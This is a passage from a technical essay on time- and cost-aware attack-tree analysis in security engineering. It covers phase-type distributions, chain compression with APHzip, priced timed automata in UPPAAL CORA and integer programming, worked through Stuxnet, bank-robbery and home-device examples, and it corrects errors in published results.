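The shape of the distribution matters most for short deadlines. Kriaa estimated that Stuxnet needed 15 days on average to infect a control computer, and used an exponential distribution. Arnold and colleagues kept the mean but used an Erlang distribution, erl(3, 0.2). The worm's chance of completing the step on the first day is 6.4% under the exponential and 0.1% under the Erlang. An expert who supplies only the average cannot tell which distribution the analyst will assume.

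Acyclic phase-type distributions are closed under the operations that the gates need, which means that combining two of them always yields another. In the table below, F₁ and F₂ are the CDFs of the two children, f₂ is the density of the second, meaning the slope of its CDF, and *m* and *n* are the numbers of states in the two chains, leaving out the final state:

| Gate | Time taken | CDF at time *t* | States |
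|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Minimum of the two | 1 − (1 − F₁(t))(1 − F₂(t)) | *mn* |
| AND | Maximum of the two | F₁(t) × F₂(t) | *mn* + *m* + *n* |
| Sequential AND | Sum of the two | ∫₀ᵗ F₁(t − x) f₂(x) dx | *m* + *n* |

For a sum, the second chain follows the first. For a minimum, the combined chain tracks both children at once, so it needs a state for every pair of positions, and it stops when either child finishes. A maximum needs the same states plus *m* + *n* more for the periods when one child has finished and the other is still running. Two ten-phase steps therefore need 20 states in sequence, 100 under an OR gate and 120 under an AND gate.

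The CDF of the whole tree is

F(t) = 1 − α·exp(At)·**1**.

Here α is a row of starting probabilities, A is a matrix of rates, and **1** is a column of ones. The server from earlier that requires both a password and a token makes a small enough case to write out. The rates per day are 0.5 for stealing the password, 0.25 for stealing the token and 1 for copying the file. The attacker starts with nothing, so α = (1, 0, 0, 0), and A is:

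| From \ to | Nothing stolen | Token only | Password only | Both, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing stolen** | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Token only** | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Password only** | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Both, copying** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Each entry off the diagonal is the rate of moving from one state to another, and each diagonal entry is minus the total rate of leaving that state. Each of the first three rows adds up to zero. The last row adds up to −1 because the chain leaves that state for the final one, "file copied", which is not in the matrix. The entries below the diagonal are zero because the attacker never loses anything already stolen.

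The matrix exponential exp(At) is the sum I + At + (At)²/2 + (At)³/6 + …, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying it by α gives the probability of being in each state at time *t*. After two days, the attacker has nothing with probability 22.3%, only the token with 14.5%, only the password with 38.3%, and both but is still copying with 12.6%. The column of ones adds these up to 87.8%, so the file is gone with probability 12.2%. Carrying out the multiplication for every *t* gives

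F(t) = 1 − 2e^(−0.5t) − (4/3)e^(−0.25t) + 4e^(−0.75t) − (5/3)e^(−t).

### Keeping the chain small

Different chains can have exactly the same distribution of finishing times, and some are much smaller than others. *Time-Dependent Analysis of Attacks* uses the tool APHzip to look for a small one. Pulungan and Hermanns explain APHzip's method in detail in *A Construction and Minimization Service for Continuous Probability Distributions*.

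APHzip first converts the chain into its ordered bidiagonal form. The states are ordered from the lowest exit rate to the highest, and each leads only to the next. The chain may start in any of these states, and the starting probabilities account for all the branching in the original chain. Every acyclic chain has exactly one such form.

If copying the file takes 2.67 days on average instead of one, its rate is 0.375 per day. The ordered bidiagonal form then has four waits in a line, with means of 4, 2.67, 2 and 1.33 days. The chain starts at the first wait with probability one third and at the second with probability two thirds.

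To see whether any of these states is unnecessary, APHzip uses the Laplace–Stieltjes transform, which turns an exponential wait with rate λ into the fraction λ/(s + λ) and turns waits in a row into a product of such fractions. The transform of the whole chain is

0.09375(s + 0.375) / [(s + 0.25)(s + 0.375)(s + 0.5)(s + 0.75)].

The factor (s + 0.375) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and the chain needs one fewer state. The remaining transform describes three consecutive waits with means of 4, 2 and 1.33 days. The distribution of the total time is unchanged, including its mean of 7.33 days. However, the states of the shorter chain no longer correspond to particular events in the attack, so none of them stands for "password stolen". With the original copying time of one day, nothing cancels and the chain needs at least four states.

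APHzip repeats this test for each state and removes a state only if the factor cancels and none of the new starting probabilities is negative. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of states, so it helps to compress after every gate instead of building the full chain. Pulungan and Hermanns proved that the result is almost surely the smallest chain possible, meaning that the exceptions form a set of measure zero.

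APHzip's *Case Studies* includes a reliability model of a computer with three processors, two memory modules and a bus. With 100 phases per component, the full chain would have more than a trillion states. APHzip reduced it to 2,679 states, and the largest intermediate chain had 208,500.

This example compresses well because the processors are identical and so are the memory modules. With one phase per component, 21 states shrink to 6, since each state only has to record how many processors are working, not which ones. This reduction isn't available for a tree whose leaves all have different rates. In a 2008 paper whose abstract appears in APHzip's *Publications*, Pulungan and Hermanns proved that even the smallest chain for the maximum of several Erlang distributions grows exponentially with the number of distributions. An AND gate over many steps, each with many phases, will therefore need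 a large chain however good the compression is.

### The bank robbery by hand

The tree for the bank robbery, with which Arnold and colleagues introduce their method, has five leaves, few enough to check with a calculator. These are the probabilities that each step, if started at time zero, is complete by *t* = 1:

| Basic attack step | Distribution | Mean | Done by *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into the bank | exp(1) | 1.00 | 0.632 |
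| Find the key | exp(2) | 0.50 | 0.865 |
| Get the combination from an employee | exp(1) | 1.00 | 0.632 |
| Cut the safe open | erl(2, 3) | 0.67 | 0.801 |
| Escape | exp(5) | 0.20 | 0.993 |

They first treat the sequential gate as a plain AND. The robbers have both key and combination with probability 0.865 × 0.632 = 0.547. The safe is open by one route or the other with probability 1 − (1 − 0.547)(1 − 0.801) = 0.910. The robbery succeeds with probability

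0.632 × 0.910 × 0.993 = 0.57.

They then report that their tool gives 0.57 for the sequential tree as well. That can't be right. Suppose the safe were already open, so that the robbers only had to break in and escape. The time for those two steps in a row has the density

g(u) = 1.25(e^(−u) − e^(−5u)),

and integrating it from 0 to 1 gives 0.542. Having to open a safe as well can't raise the probability to 0.57.

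The correct value takes a little more work. The safe is still closed a time *s* after the robbers start on it if they have neither cut it open nor obtained both the key and the combination:

S(s) = (e^(−s) + e^(−2s) − e^(−3s)) × (1 + 3s)e^(−3s)

If breaking in and escaping take *u* in total, the robbers have 1 − *u* left for the safe. The cases to subtract from 0.542 are those in which that is too little:

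F(1) = 0.5418 − ∫₀¹ g(u) S(1 − u) du

Substituting *s* = 1 − *u* and writing J(a) for the integral of (1 + 3s)e^(−as) from 0 to 1 splits the integral into

1.25e^(−1) [J(3) + J(4) − J(5)] − 1.25e^(−5) [J(−1) + J(0) − J(1)].

The first bracket is 0.6856 and the second is 5.7934, so the integral is 0.3153 − 0.0488 = 0.2665. The robbers therefore succeed by *t* = 1 with probability 0.275, less than half the published figure.

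The plain AND gives such a high answer because it starts all five steps together, so the robbers can escape before they enter the building. The error is worse for short deadlines. By *t* = 0.5 the plain AND gives 21%, while the correct figure for the sequence is 5%. The error disappears for long deadlines, since both figures approach 100%. An analyst who ignores order will therefore be most wrong about how much an attacker can do in a short time, which is what defenders care about most.

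Arnold and colleagues meant the example to illustrate their theorem that putting each leaf's probability at time *t* into an ordinary untimed tree gives the same answer as the timed analysis. The theorem holds only for trees without sequential gates, so this tree, which has them, is the wrong example. A Markov chain is unnecessary for trees the theorem covers, because multiplying probabilities from the bottom up is enough.

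It isn't clear where the second 0.57 came from. The article's formula for a sum misprints the density f₂ as the CDF F₂, which would make the "probability" grow without limit, but the tool builds sums from matrices and doesn't use that formula. The Stuxnet results also show that the tool can add durations correctly. If the worm starts on day zero, it is 98.6% likely to have infected a control computer by day 40. Under a plain AND, making that step faster could therefore add at most 1.4 percentage points to the probability of success, but Arnold and colleagues report a gain of 17.6 points.

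### What held Stuxnet up

The durations in the Stuxnet tree range from less than an hour to a month. The worm gets in on a USB drive (two days on average) and spreads through the office network by several routes, some of which take only an hour or two. Reaching a control computer takes 15 days. On one type of controller, the worm then spends 30 days collecting data and 48 minutes sending false commands. On another type, it spends 30 days intercepting signals and one day altering them. The time the centrifuges take to fail has an Erlang distribution with 20 phases and a mean of one day.

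The complete chain had 94 states, which APHzip reduced to 56, and the analysis took about a second. That made it practical to run the whole thing 15 times, once as it stood and once for each leaf with a changed distribution. These are the reported increases in the probability of success, in percentage points:

| Basic attack step changed | By day 20 | By day 40 | By day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection of a control computer | 7.4 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
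| Collecting data | 2.5 | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Intercepting signals | 3.2 | 12.3 | 8.0 |
| Injection via USB | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Failure of the centrifuges | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Altering signals | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Peer-to-peer communication | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Contact with the attackers' server | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Spread by removable media | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| All others | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

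Arnold and colleagues say in their text that they doubled each step's expected time, but in the table's caption they say that they doubled its rate, which halves the time. Only the caption fits the numbers. Doubling a step's time can't make the attack more likely to succeed by day 40, yet every change in the table is an increase or zero. One of their graphs also shows the success curve for an "increased rate" of infecting the control computer.

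The table therefore shows how much worse the outcome is for defenders if the attackers speed up a step. Defenders want to know the effect of slowing a step down, which may differ in size, although the long waits would matter most in either case. Arnold and colleagues concluded that defenders should give priority to the top three steps. That means strict rules on the USB drives and laptops that enter a control room, and closer monitoring of the controllers.

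The ranking depends on the deadline. With a 20-day deadline, intercepting signals matters more than collecting data, but with a 60-day deadline it matters much less. The ranking also depends on the site. Stuxnet ran different code on the two types of controller, so in a plant with only one type, only one of these steps would matter. In the table, speeding up either step helps the attacker, whereas Kriaa's 60% is for a plant with one type of controller.

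### An exam paper and a payment box

Adding time to a tree can also help defenders choose between countermeasures. In another of Arnold and colleagues' cases, a student wants to steal an upcoming exam by breaking into an office, hacking a mailbox or file repository, or persuading the lecturer to hand it over. The school is open for 12 hours and can afford one countermeasure. It can buy safe deposit boxes, which would rule out stealing a key, or forbid staff to email exams, which would rule out every attack on the mailbox.

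The ban on emailing exams worked better, cutting the probability of theft within 12 hours by a third. This reduction depends on each countermeasure blocking its part of the tree completely. The ban is less likely to do so consistently than a deposit box, because a busy lecturer may ignore it.

The result also depends on the student pursuing every route under the OR gate at once. Suppose there are two routes, each with a 50% chance of working in time. A student who tries both succeeds 75% of the time, and blocking one route reduces this to 50%, also a cut of a third. But blocking that route has no effect on a student who would have used only the other one.

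The exam tree has 12 leaves, two fewer than the Stuxnet tree, yet its chain has 15,121 states before compression and 160 afterwards. Arnold and colleagues attribute this kind of growth to leaves with many phases. The position of those leaves presumably matters too, because the numbers of phases add when steps follow one another, as most of Stuxnet's do, but multiply when steps run in parallel, as the student's routes do.

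The largest case came from TREsPASS, a European research project studying a television set-top box that would let elderly or disabled people pay for shopping from home. The attacker was a carer who wanted to steal from them. The tree had 148 nodes, 92 of them leaves, and the full chain would have had about ten billion states. Arnold and colleagues estimated that compressing and analysing the chain in one piece would take several weeks.

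Instead, they cut the tree into nine subtrees that met only at OR gates. They computed a success curve for each one and then combined the nine curves at each point in time:

F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₁(t))(1 − F₂(t)) … (1 − F₉(t))

The nine chains had 647 states in total, or 482 after compression, and the whole analysis took just over nine minutes. The details of the tree are confidential, so outsiders can't check the curve.

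### Independence and shared steps

Arnold and colleagues justified cutting the tree by arguing that the subtrees shared no nodes and were therefore independent. But branches that share no nodes can still depend on the same facts. For example, a carer whom the resident trusts completely will find it easier both to borrow the payment card and to learn the password.

Assuming that steps are independent can change the estimated risk a lot. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance of being done by the deadline. If they are independent, an AND gate gives 25% and an OR gate gives 75%. If they succeed or fail together, for example because both depend on whether the victim is careless, both gates give 50%. In that case, assuming independence halves the estimated risk of an attack that needs both steps and raises the estimate for one that needs either step from 50% to 75%.

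A step that appears in two places causes a similar problem. Suppose the attacker has to get into a building and into a server. One stolen password opens both, or the attacker can pick the building's lock and exploit a flaw in the server. If each of the three steps has a 50% chance of being done in time, the attacker has a 62.5% chance of succeeding, either with the password or with the other two steps together. Calculating from the bottom up gives 75% for the building and 75% for the server, and multiplying the two gives 56.25%. This is too low because it treats the password theft as two separate thefts, one of which may succeed while the other fails.

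Arnold and colleagues' definition of a tree allows such sharing, but they assume there is none when they prove that timed and untimed calculations agree. In *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga found that existing methods either computed only particular quantities or did not work on attack trees in general. Sharing remains a difficulty even when durations are fixed. In 2021, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga described efficiently finding the shortest attack on a general tree with ordered steps as an open problem, since the fastest method was still to list every minimal attack. They proposed translating the tree into an optimisation problem instead.

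### Success in the end

In Arnold and colleagues' model, every attack succeeds eventually. Each leaf's CDF rises to 1, so the CDF of the whole tree does too, whatever combination of minimums, maximums and sums it uses. They acknowledge this, writing that "when given enough time, any system can be compromised".

Kumar, Guck and Stoelinga also accept it in *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees* (2015). They studied an attack by a malicious insider using ATCalc, a tool developed from a fault-tree analysis program. In their trees, a gate sends an activation signal to start its children, and each leaf sends back a success signal after an exponentially distributed delay. The trees can also include countermeasures, each with a detection step followed by a mitigation step. In the insider case, countermeasures made the attacker take much longer, but Kumar and colleagues still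 concluded that an attacker with ample time would succeed.

The certainty comes in with the way they set the rates. They begin with a step's probability of success, *p*, and convert it into a rate with

λ = −ln(1 − p)/t.

A step with a 10% chance of success in 10 hours gets a rate of about 0.0105 per hour, which implies a 65% chance within 100 hours and 99% within 500. This extrapolation is reasonable if the 10% means that the work is slow and few attackers finish it in 10 hours. It is wrong if the 10% means that only one target in ten has the flaw the attack needs, because the step can't succeed against the other nine, however long the attacker tries.

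The two Stuxnet models differ on this point. Kriaa's keeps both kinds of uncertainty and its curve levels off at 60%, whereas Arnold and colleagues' tree drops the fixed probabilities, so its curve climbs towards 100%. Multiplying that whole curve by 0.6 would roughly correct this. The steps in the sensitivity table would keep their order, but every gain would shrink, so the 17.6 points for infecting the control computer would become about 10.6.

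### "What if" and guessed rates

Arnold and colleagues conceded that realistic timings are hard to get and that attackers are "notoriously unpredictable", and noted that some would conclude that the results should not be trusted. They argued that the benefit lies in asking "what if" questions about how the result changes when a step becomes faster, a defence removes a branch, or the designer chooses a different layout.

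Such comparisons, like the percentage changes on the Unix network, still hold if every rate is wrong by the same factor and the deadline is scaled to match. They are less reliable if some of the guessed rates are further off than others.

One entry in Kriaa's table of estimates for Stuxnet is inconsistent. The table gives the mean time for intercepting signals as one month, but the rate printed beside it, 8.36 × 10⁻⁷ per second, corresponds to about 14 days. Arnold and colleagues used the month. With the printed rate, the step would have been slightly more than twice as fast, which is almost exactly the change they tested in their sensitivity analysis, and the probability of success by day 40 would have been at least 12 percentage points higher.

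Parameter synthesis solves for all the combinations of values that would change the answer, so unlike changing one leaf at a time, it can show what happens when several guesses are wrong together. Choosing among those combinations still requires evidence of how long real intrusions take.

For Stuxnet, the finding least sensitive to this uncertainty is that the step that carries the worm onto a control computer matters most. It ranks first at all three deadlines, and the attack needs it whichever type of controller the plant has. But by day 60 it leads data collection by only 1.3 points, and a modest error in either the 15-day or the 30-day estimate could erase that lead.

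## The cheapest attack on a home device before a deadline

The Stuxnet tree gives the probability of success by each day, but its steps have no costs, and its attacker pursues every route at once. An attacker with a limited budget has to choose between routes, and the cheapest may take too long while the fastest may cost more than the target is worth. Finding the cheapest attack that meets a deadline requires modeling time and cost together.

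A small example comes from Kumar, Schivo and colleagues, in *Effective Analysis of Attack Trees* (2018), who built ATTop, a tool that translates attack trees into timed automata. The attacker wants to run a malicious script on an internet-connected device in somebody's home:

| Basic attack step | Purpose | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a network port | Wired connection | $10 | 1 hour |
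| Spoof a MAC address | Wired connection | $50 | 0.5 hours |
| Find the wireless network | Wireless connection | $10 | 5 hours |
| Break the WPA keys | Wireless connection | $100 | 2 hours |
| Get credentials | Access to the home network | $100 | 10 hours |
| Exploit a software flaw | Control of the device | $10 | 1 hour |
| Run the malicious script | Final step | $100 | 0.5 hours |

A MAC address identifies a piece of network hardware, and WPA keys protect a wireless network. To get into the home network, the attacker needs credentials and a wired or wireless connection. Only then can the attacker exploit the flaw and then run the script. The tree therefore has a sequential AND gate at the top, an AND gate that joins the credentials to the connection, and an OR gate for the choice between wired and wireless. Each kind of connection has an AND gate over its own two steps.

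### Prices on waiting and moving

*Priced Timed Automata* (Behrmann, Larsen and Rasmussen, 2005) defines a priced timed automaton, in which both waiting and moving can have a price, as (L, E, l₀, I, P). L is the set of locations, and the automaton starts in l₀. E is the set of edges, each with a guard and a list of clocks that it resets to zero. I gives each location its invariant. P gives each location and edge a price, which is zero or a positive whole number.

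Taking an edge *e* costs P(e), and waiting for *d* units of time in a location *l* costs d × P(l). The cost of a run is the sum of these amounts. If several automata run side by side, their waiting costs add up.

Behrmann and colleagues illustrate this with an automaton that has two clocks and three locations. Its numbers fit an invented attack in which the attacker prepares at home for $1 an hour and then works from a rented server for $2 an hour. The attack takes at least two hours, including at least one on the server. Clock *x* measures the total time, and clock *y* restarts when the attacker moves to the server.

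An attacker who rents the server immediately and works there for two hours pays $4. Working two hours at home and one on the server also costs $4. Working one hour in each place costs $3, and no other run is cheaper.

### Signals between steps and gates

ATTop turns each leaf and gate into its own automaton. The automaton for a step that lasts five time units has three locations, Init, Active and Completed. It waits in Init for a signal to start, and a clock *x* then measures how long the step has been running. Active has the invariant x ≤ 5, and the edge out of it has the guard x ≥ 5, so the automaton must leave after exactly five units. As it leaves, it sends a signal that the step is complete. The edge into Active can carry a fixed price, such as $100 for credentials, and Active itself can carry an hourly wage.

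*Analysis of Attack Trees with Timed Automata* (Wolters, 2016) provides templates for steps with a minimum and a maximum duration and for steps with a random duration. When a model checker searches for the fastest attack, it can assign the minimum duration to every step that has a minimum and a maximum. The resulting time is the earliest possible finish, which may be much earlier than a typical one.

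The gates pass signals to start down the tree and signals of completion back up:

| Gate | What it starts | When it signals completion |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All its children | When every child has finished, in any order |
| OR | Whichever children the attacker chooses | When one child has finished |
| Sequential AND | Its first child, then each later child when the one before it has finished | When the last child has finished |

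For the home device, the top gate starts the attempt to get into the network. The AND gate below it starts the search for credentials and the attempt to connect at the same time. When both have finished, it signals the top gate, which starts the exploit and later the script.

If the OR gate always started both of its children instead of allowing a choice, the attacker would pay for both a wired and a wireless connection, and the cheapest attack would cost $380 instead of $270.

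### How UPPAAL CORA finds the minimum cost

Clocks can take any value, so even the attacker with the rented server has infinitely many possible runs. The attacker could move to the server after 60 minutes, 61 minutes or any time in between. *Minimum-Cost Reachability for Priced Timed Automata* proved that an algorithm can still find the minimum cost. The proof divided the clock values into very small regions, which is too inefficient for practical use. *As Cheap as Possible* (Larsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2001) replaced the regions with priced zones, which can be much larger.

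A zone is a set of clock values defined by limits on the clocks and on the differences between them, such as x ≤ 2 or x − y ≤ 3. A priced zone also has a linear formula for the cost of reaching each point. In the server example, an attacker who moves to the server after *x* hours has spent *x* dollars. The attacker then spends $2 an hour while both clocks advance, so the cost is always x + y. The attack can finish once *x* is at least 2 and *y* is at least 1, so the lowest cost is $3. This calculation covers every possible time for the move.

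Resetting a clock can complicate the cost formula. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a zone with the cost 2 − x + 2y, in which *x* lies between 2 and 7 and *y* must be at least 2 and at least x − 3. After an edge resets *y*, only the lowest cost for each *x* matters. That cost is 6 − x when *x* is at most 5 (reached at *y* = 2) and x − 4 when *x* is larger (reached at *y* = x − 3). No single linear formula covers both ranges, so the algorithm has to split the zone in two.

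UPPAAL CORA, a version of the model checker UPPAAL, uses priced zones to search for the cheapest run. It keeps a list of zones still to explore and the cost of the best complete run found so far. It takes a zone from the list and discards it if an explored zone already covers the same states at no greater cost, or if the zone's lowest cost plus an estimate of what the rest of the run must cost is no lower than that of the best complete run. If it keeps the zone and the zone reaches the goal, it records the cost. If the zone doesn't reach the goal, it adds the zones that can follow to the list. When the list is empty, the best cost found is the minimum.

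*Model Checking One-Clock Priced Timed Automata* describes this search as a form of A*, an algorithm often used for route planning. The user supplies the estimate of the remaining cost, which must never be too high, or the search might discard the cheapest attack. For the home device, the last two steps always cost $110. Suppose CORA has found the wired attack for $270 and then reaches a partial attack in which credentials and a wireless connection have cost $210. With the last two steps, that attack will cost at least $320, so CORA can discard it.

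The same method can find the fastest attack if the analyst sets the cost of every step to zero and adds one automaton that accumulates one unit of cost per unit of time.

### Putting the deadline into the query

The UPPAAL query E<> toplevel.completed checks whether some run eventually completes the top of the tree. To add a deadline, the analyst needs a clock that is never reset and a condition that this clock is still below the limit when the top is completed. ATTop lets users choose such conditions without writing the formula. One of its example queries checks whether an attack can succeed within 10 days for less than $900. Clocks can only be compared with whole numbers, so a step of half an hour is written as 30 minutes.

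A deadline makes the search larger because CORA can no longer discard a partial attack whenever it finds a cheaper way to reach the same point. It has to keep the more expensive attack if that one gets there sooner, since the cheaper one may finish too late.

A deadline can start partway through an attack. *Hackers vs. Security* (Arias, Budde and colleagues, 2019) describes thieves who bribe a museum guard for €500 and force a door for €100, which takes hours. An alarm goes off only when they have done both, and the police arrive ten minutes later. The thieves need two minutes to take the treasure. Leaving by the emergency exit is free but takes another ten minutes, so the police catch them. Leaving by helicopter costs €500 and takes three minutes, so they escape. The cheapest successful robbery therefore costs €1,100 instead of €600, and working faster before the alarm would not reduce that.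 A timed automaton can represent this deadline with a clock that starts when the alarm goes off.

### A stolen program and a Unix machine

*Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis via Priced Timed Automata* (Kumar, Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015) used CORA to find the cheapest attack in a tree and the path to it, three years before ATTop. Its model can include an attacker's time, budget, skill and appetite for risk. It also allows sequential gates and steps shared by several branches. In tests on standard cases, the results agreed with earlier published analyses. This is good evidence that the translation from trees to automata works, but it can't show that the durations and costs are realistic.

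Arias and colleagues later repeated two of these cases and added defences. In the first, which they based on a real one, a company steals a competitor's program, builds it into its own product and puts that product on the market first. After the theft, the company needs another 30 days and €3,000. Adding up their figures for each way of stealing the program gives:

| Method of theft | Product on the market after | Total cost |
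|---|---|---|
| Hire a robber | 43 days | €7,500 |
| Hire a hacker | 54 days | €4,000 |
| Bribe a programmer | 55 days | €5,000 |

The cheapest attack costs €7,500 if the deadline is between 43 and 53 days, and €4,000 if it is 54 days or more. These attacks are on a Pareto curve, which leaves out any attack if another is cheaper without being slower, or faster without costing more. Bribery is left out because hiring a hacker is both cheaper and slightly faster.

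The competitor can defend itself with secure coding rooms, which stop the robber, and intrusion detection, which can stop the hacker. If both work, bribery is the only method left. Together they delay the earliest attack by 12 days but raise the minimum cost by only €1,000. If an analyst had deleted bribery from the tree because it was never the best option, they would have concluded that the program was safe.

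The other case is Weiss's tree of ways to gain administrator rights on a Unix machine. The fastest attack takes 2,942 minutes, about two days, and involves breaking into the computer centre to reach a terminal where somebody is already logged in. The cheapest attacks cost €100. The slowest, looking over the administrator's shoulder, takes 16 days.

### A fast attack that is not the cheapest

The two attacks on the home device differ only in how the attacker connects:

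Wired: $10 + $50 + $100 + $10 + $100 = $270

Wireless: $10 + $100 + $100 + $10 + $100 = $320

Both take 11.5 hours. The attacker can connect during the ten hours it takes to get the credentials, and then needs another 1.5 hours for the exploit and the script.

Kumar and colleagues found the minimum cost of $270 with ADTool 2.0, an attack-tree program that, as Wolters points out, handles only one quantity at a time. They found the minimum time with UPPAAL, which took 6.5 seconds including the translations. UPPAAL also returned a run that achieves it:

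| Basic attack step | Start (minutes) | End (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Find the wireless network | 0 | 300 |
| Break the WPA keys | 0 | 120 |
| Get credentials | 0 | 600 |
| Exploit a software flaw | 600 | 660 |
| Run the malicious script | 660 | 690 |

This attack uses the wireless connection and costs $320. It correctly answers how fast the attacker can be, because the two routes take the same time and the query did not include cost. However, the caption under the drawing of the tree wrongly labels it the cheapest attack. A homeowner who relied on that caption might protect the wireless network and leave the cheaper route open. Computing the minimum time first, and then the lowest cost among attacks that finish within 690 minutes, avoids this error.

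The run contains another mistake. The attacker finishes breaking the keys after two hours but does not find the network until three hours later. The tree allows this because it joins the two steps with a plain AND gate instead of a sequential one. Correcting the gate lengthens the wireless route from five hours to seven, but the whole attack still takes 11.5 hours because the credentials take ten. The error is therefore not visible in the total time, but it is obvious in the step-by-step run that the model checker prints.

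### The price of being in a hurry

With these figures, the cost-against-deadline curve has a single step. No attack succeeds in less than 11.5 hours, and for any deadline of 11.5 hours or more the cheapest attack costs $270. To add a trade-off between time and money, suppose the attacker can also buy working credentials for $400, delivered within an hour. The published tree doesn't include this option.

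The new curve can be worked out by hand. Each part of the tree gets a list of cost and time pairs instead of a single number. At a gate, the costs add up, and the times combine according to the kind of gate. A pair can be dropped if another costs no more and takes no longer.

| Part of the tree | Useful combinations |
|---|---|
| Connection | $60 in 1 hour |
| Credentials | $100 in 10 hours, or $400 in 1 hour |
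| Access to the home network | $160 in 10 hours, or $460 in 1 hour |
| Whole attack | $270 in 11.5 hours, or $570 in 2.5 hours |

The wireless connection drops out immediately, since it costs $110 and takes five hours. The complete curve is:

| Deadline | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|
| Less than 2.5 hours | None |
| From 2.5 to just under 11.5 hours | $570 |
| 11.5 hours or more | $270 |

CORA could find the same curve with repeated queries. The analyst asks for the lowest cost without a deadline, then for the shortest time at that cost, and then for the lowest cost of any attack that finishes sooner. The analyst repeats the last two queries until no faster attack exists.

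If the deadline is the defenders' response window, shortening it from 12 hours to 11 more than doubles the cost of the cheapest attack. Shortening it further to 3 hours doesn't change that cost, but at 2 hours no attack in the tree succeeds. A security team that measured progress only by its average response time would miss these thresholds.

Disabling the wired ports also affects the two attackers differently. One who can wait 11.5 hours pays only $50 more and loses no time. One who buys the credentials pays $620 and needs at least 6.5 hours instead of 2.5. That minimum rises to 8.5 hours with the correct sequential gate on the wireless route. The mistake in the published tree did not change the original total, but with the ports disabled it understates the minimum by two hours.

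The thresholds are only as accurate as the durations. If the attacker has to find the port before choosing which MAC address to spoof, the fast attack takes 3 hours instead of 2.5. Defenders who respond in 2.75 hours would then be just in time, although the first tree shows them as too late.

### One attacker or several

The fast attack requires the attacker to look for a port, spoof an address and buy credentials all at once, which may take several people. Arias and colleagues therefore let the analyst assign each node of a tree to a person. The durations of two steps under an AND gate add up if one person performs both, but only the longer one counts if two people share them.

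Arias and colleagues' version of the home device tree includes defences and four extra minutes for getting into the network. The fastest attack takes 694 minutes if different people connect to the network and get the credentials, and 784 minutes if one person does everything. To get the longer time from ATTop's automata, the analyst would have to replace a plain AND gate with a sequential one. Arias and colleagues object that a sequential gate should mean that one step depends on another, not that the attacker has too few people to do both at once.

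With the durations in the original tree and the invented option of buying credentials, the earliest finishing times are:

| Number of attackers | Attack for $570 | Attack for $270 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 13 hours |
| 2 | 3 hours | 11.5 hours |
| 3 | 2.5 hours | 11.5 hours |

A lone attacker who uses the wireless route and the cheap credentials needs 18.5 hours. The wired route is now both cheaper and faster, so the two routes no longer tie.

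These figures assume that every step keeps somebody busy from start to finish. If getting credentials means sending a deceptive email and waiting ten hours for a reply, one person can do something else in the meantime, and the shorter times may apply. A tree that lists only a duration for each step doesn't show how much of that time is spent waiting. The prices may also change, since a second attacker would probably expect payment.

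The number of attackers matters even more when attempts fail. In the stolen-program example, suppose the robbery and the network attack fail but the bribe works. The product is then on the market after 55 days if separate people try all three at once, or after 92 days if one person tries them one after another. *Truth or dare* (2018), Kumar's doctoral thesis, adds a sequential OR gate for attackers who try alternatives in order.

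### When there are too many states

An exhaustive search is practical for seven steps, but Kumar and colleagues say the main limit on CORA is how rapidly the number of states grows. Arias and colleagues report that the 2015 model of the Unix tree took more than three minutes just to establish that an attack was possible. Their own model, which has no clocks and treats durations as ordinary numbers, did this in a few milliseconds. But it had more states, and they report that its computations took roughly three times as long overall.

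The calculation with pairs analyses the home device without a search. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that such bottom-up calculations are correct for trees with sequential gates, provided that no step appears in more than one branch. When branches share steps, finding a smallest attack is NP-hard even without sequential gates, so no known algorithm is fast on every such tree. For these trees, the researchers use binary decision diagrams, which represent all the combinations of steps as a chain of yes-or-no decisions. The calculation visits each point in the diagram only once, but the diagram can become enormous.

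Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga use integer programming to find the minimum attack time in trees that have both shared steps and sequential gates. Every node *v* has an unknown finishing time f_v, and the solver minimizes the top node's finishing time. A leaf can't finish before its duration has passed, and an AND gate can't finish until all its children have finished.

An OR gate needs a switch for each child. For the home device, the switches are *a* for the wired connection and *b* for the wireless one. Each is either 0 or 1, and at least one must be 1. The rules are

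f_connection ≥ f_wired + 21(a − 1)

f_connection ≥ f_wireless + 21(b − 1)

a + b ≥ 1.

If *a* is 1, the connection can't be ready before the wired route is. If *a* is 0, the rule subtracts 21 hours and has no effect, because all the steps in the tree together take only 20 hours. A sequential gate needs a rule for each pair of steps it puts in order, and these rules apply only if the attack uses the gate.

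Large attack trees from industry are usually confidential, so Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga compared integer programming with listing the possible attacks on 2,400 artificial trees, which had up to 262 nodes and were assembled from nine published trees. They stopped any calculation after 10,000 seconds. Listing failed on about 4% of the trees with up to 160 nodes. Integer programming solved every tree, including the larger ones, in less than 20 seconds. Splitting a tree into parts that connect to the rest at only one node made listing much faster but slightly slowed integer programming, perhaps because the solver already did something similar.

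They did not compare its speed with that of priced timed automata, because the two methods define minimum time differently. They argue that the automata give only a lower bound on the true minimum, because the resulting run may be impossible. For example, one gate may require step *a* before step *b* while another requires *b* before *a*. No attack can satisfy both, but automata that start steps whenever a gate requires them may still produce a finishing time. This error is a safe one for defenders, because it makes the attacker seem faster than is possible. It doesn't affect the home device, because that tree has no shared steps.

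Integer programming has not replaced priced timed automata for calculating attack costs. In their overview of methods, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues list these automata for computing minimum cost and Pareto curves in trees with both shared steps and sequential gates. They describe finding an efficient method for all such quantities as an open problem.

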